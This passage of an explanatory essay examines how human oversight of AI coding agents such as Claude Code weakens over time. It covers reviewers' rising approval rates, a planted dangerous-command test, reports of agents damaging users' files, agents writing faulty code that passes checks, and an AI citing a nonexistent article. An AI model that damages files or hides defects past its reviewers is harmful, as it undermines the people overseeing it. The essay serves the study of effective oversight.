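Approving more code makes sense if the code has improved, and the companies behind all four agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of habituation in how much reviewers wrote. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). The researchers argue that reviewers with justified trust would have approved more code while inspecting it as closely as before.

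Comments are a doubtful measure of inspection, though. Reviewers often comment to point out problems, so an equally careful reviewer would write less about better code. Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after the proposal instead of 3.9, but that time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

The proposals did not get shorter, so a change in length doesn't explain the rise in approval of AI code. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. This is evidence against the code having improved, because new and experienced reviewers would both have received the better code. However, people gain experience as time passes, and a statistical model can't separate the two effects well with so few reviews per person. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code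 in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. A rise in approval only for AI code could mean that people had grown used to it or that it had improved.

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers became more approving over time and wrote less. They favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, but acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, so their data don't show whether reviewers missed more defects. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, reviewers gave approval less than half the time.

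### Experienced users of Claude Code

Someone can review finished code carefully and still pay little attention to what an agent does while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent that deletes data or reads a secret file can do harm that doesn't show up in the finished code.

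In Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions to over 40% as users gained experience, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic suggests that the extra interruptions may come from users actively monitoring the work and having learned when to intervene.

That is plausible for software, which people can test before releasing it. But interruptions may rise partly because users who approve everything automatically have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each step can simply say no. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each step.

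Many interruptions were for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the 32% share also held for experienced users, they stepped in to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

Whether users interrupt may also depend on how easy the errors are to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. A user like this could interrupt at every visible failure,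 and so appear vigilant in the logs, while still letting hidden defects through.

### Measuring what gets through

To tell whether people are supervising AI better or checking it less, researchers need to know how many errors there were to catch, not only how many got through. For example, a reviewer might catch 15 of the 20 flawed changes in an agent's first 100, so five get through. A year later, a better agent makes ten flawed changes in 100, and she catches five. Five still get through, but the share she catches has fallen from 75% to 50%.

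Independent experts could recheck a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, from each stage of a reviewer's experience. Researchers could also give new and experienced users the same model and the same known errors, then record how many errors they catch and how often they object to sound work. If experienced users caught more errors without objecting to sound work more often, Anthropic's interpretation would be right.

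Later data from Anthropic don't settle the question. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but sorts them by how expert the user seemed at the task, not by how long the user had worked with the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. These figures are consistent with users supervising the agent by setting the direction and leaving the details to it, but they don't show whether users notice when the details are wrong.

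Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that did use known errors. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, during each person's session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

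Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Still, the result suggests that step-by-step approval offered little protection to begin with, so users who abandon it may lose little protection. The result doesn't show that they supervise better afterwards.

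### Remedies and their costs

The right remedy depends partly on why people check less. If they have decided that checking takes more effort than it's worth, as the accounts clerk might, telling them to pay attention won't make checking more worthwhile. Most of the proposed remedies also haven't been directly tested over months of real oversight.

#### Planting known errors

An organisation can add known errors to the work a reviewer checks and count how many she catches. This also makes errors more frequent, which might help keep her alert. In the flight simulations, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied.

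*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. About a quarter of the ratings had planted errors, so most of the experts' objections would have been justified. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, the same experts would catch about four errors in 1,000 outputs and raise 99 false alarms. A reviewer whose objections were usually wrong might reasonably start objecting less, so a test with many planted errors can overstate how well people do in ordinary work.

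Gan and Gan (2026) add in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that such a test measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It must also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Even a test with 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones gives only a rough estimate of a person's ability, which can reveal a large shortfall but not a small decline. At five minutes a case, that test would take almost 17 hours. Planted errors must also be harmless if someone approves them. Anthropic's were harmless because they changed only the text of the request.

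#### Reporting outcomes

People in the conversation experiments learned to resist a bad assistant only when they found out which answers were right. Yu and colleagues suggest giving code reviewers similar feedback through a dashboard that shows how each person's approval rate has changed alongside defects found later.

Quick feedback on whether the AI was right can also lead people to check less. If an agent is right 99 times in 100, accurate feedback will mostly show the reviewer that she didn't need to check. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described becoming "mindless" after seeing the system do a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, but it is unclear how long this renewed care lasts.

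The feedback will be incomplete too. Nobody learns what a refused command would have done, and a hidden defect may never be found. Automated tests give quick results, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed the tests.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. Asking people for their judgement first should therefore preserve some independence. However, people in the credit-rating and face experiments always answered first and still drifted towards the AI over time.

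An early judgement can also make people ignore good advice. The experts in the teaching-video study changed 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, although some presumably agreed with it already.

The greater drawback is the time this takes. A doctor can look at a scan before the AI marks it, but a developer who writes her own version of every change has no reason to use an agent. She could instead decide in advance what a correct change must do and how to test it, which would take less time. That might have helped the people who ran only generic checks.

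#### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of an agent's proposals, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to protect reviewers' attention. Neither group tested it. People's attention to security warnings partly recovered between days, which suggests that breaks could reduce habituation.

Moving reviewers from one agent to another may not be enough to interrupt their growing reliance. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by about nine points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex, though the samples were small. Reviewers who are new to a project also know less about what could go wrong in it. And if a team of five rotates for long enough, all five become used to the agent, instead of just one.

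Yu and colleagues also propose rechecking the work of any reviewer who gives many approvals in a row. This could work for the GitHub reviewers, who approved about a third of proposals. It would be nearly useless for Claude Code's permission requests, because users approve 97% of them. If each decision were independent, users would approve every request in more than a fifth of all runs of 50.

#### Asking for approval less often

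*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some did this to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but didn't make its effect clear, so even a careful user could have approved it. Because all the reports involved damage, they can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

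Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar permission requests. The paper suggests that each request should show whether the user could undo the action, with a stronger warning if not. Asking users better questions might also restore some scrutiny. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, so closer scrutiny may not explain the whole gap.

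Companies have begun to use software to determine which actions need a person's approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic reports that its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

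Human review would have added almost nothing to Anthropic's automated check. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then takes over when the agent keeps attempting actions the software flags as dangerous, and has had little recent practice at judging them.

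#### Practising without help

Some regulators require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, a nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

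There is some evidence that recent practice matters more than long experience. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they could land by hand than total flying experience. But employers have to make sure the practice happens. The US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, and three years later government inspectors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

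Gan and Gan also built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses people and an automated checker to find errors. When the checker gets better, human skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation saves money by paying for less practice. The table shows the results if the checker breaks down after working for a long time.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After ten periods without it |
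|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from assumptions about costs and learning, not from observations of real reviewers. Managers in the model are not complacent, since they foresee the loss of skill and accept it. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8% against 15.0%). Its lack of practised staff matters most if errors are especially harmful or common when the checker fails, for example because an attacker waits for that moment.

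Practice takes working time, and the loss of skill it is meant to prevent is uncertain, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Organisations can prepare for a breakdown in other ways, such as postponing decisions or accepting more false alarms. In the model, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises the last organisation's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

### What Article 14 requires

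The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply such a system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

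These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will now apply from December 2, 2027. Rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply, the one on quality management.

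#### Awareness and behaviour

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the article's wording requires companies to make awareness of automation bias possible, not to reduce the bias. A supplier might conclude that a paragraph in the manual is enough. The image-classification experiments give little reason to expect that to work, since a warning did not improve people's judgements in them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the article as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely, because it also requires oversight to be effective.

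Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch between what causes automation bias and who is responsible for it. The duty falls on the supplier, who controls the system's design and instructions, but the employer who uses the system controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions. Article 26 requires that employer to choose competent, trained people and give them authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly extend the duty to employers.

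Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision can't prove over-reliance. An overseer who approved an unfair rejection of a job applicant may have deferred to the software, or may have considered the case and made the same mistake independently. Experts could examine records for signs of over-reliance, such as approvals that took only a few seconds. Companies might also protect themselves by encouraging overseers to overrule the system too often, and the extra human errors would harm job or loan applicants.

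#### Compliance after the first year

Most of Article 14 concerns how a company designs and supplies a system, but the quality of oversight also depends on the people using it, who change over time. Suppose a bank's new overseers catch 80% of planted errors in a credit-scoring system during their first week. A year later they catch 50%, because they have had few real errors to find and more applications to process. The screen, the manual and the stop button have not changed, and the overseers can still define automation bias correctly.

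For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article adds a stricter safeguard. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4%. But if both have come to trust the system after a year of accurate matches, they are likely to miss many of the same false matches, and the second person will add much less protection.

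Requiring approval of every action would not solve the problem, because the paid testers refused so few dangerous commands. Anthropic opposes such rules and argues that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. As a supplier of agents, it has an interest in fewer mandatory approvals, but its experiment supports the argument. Someone would still have to test repeatedly whether people can intervene effectively.

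Gan and Gan note that neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how overseers should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. They suggest rules like those for reactor operators, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. Standards for Article 14 could include such tests, but there is little evidence on how often to repeat them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops with experts who graded tests alongside an AI, calls for long-term studies of people who regularly oversee AI at work.
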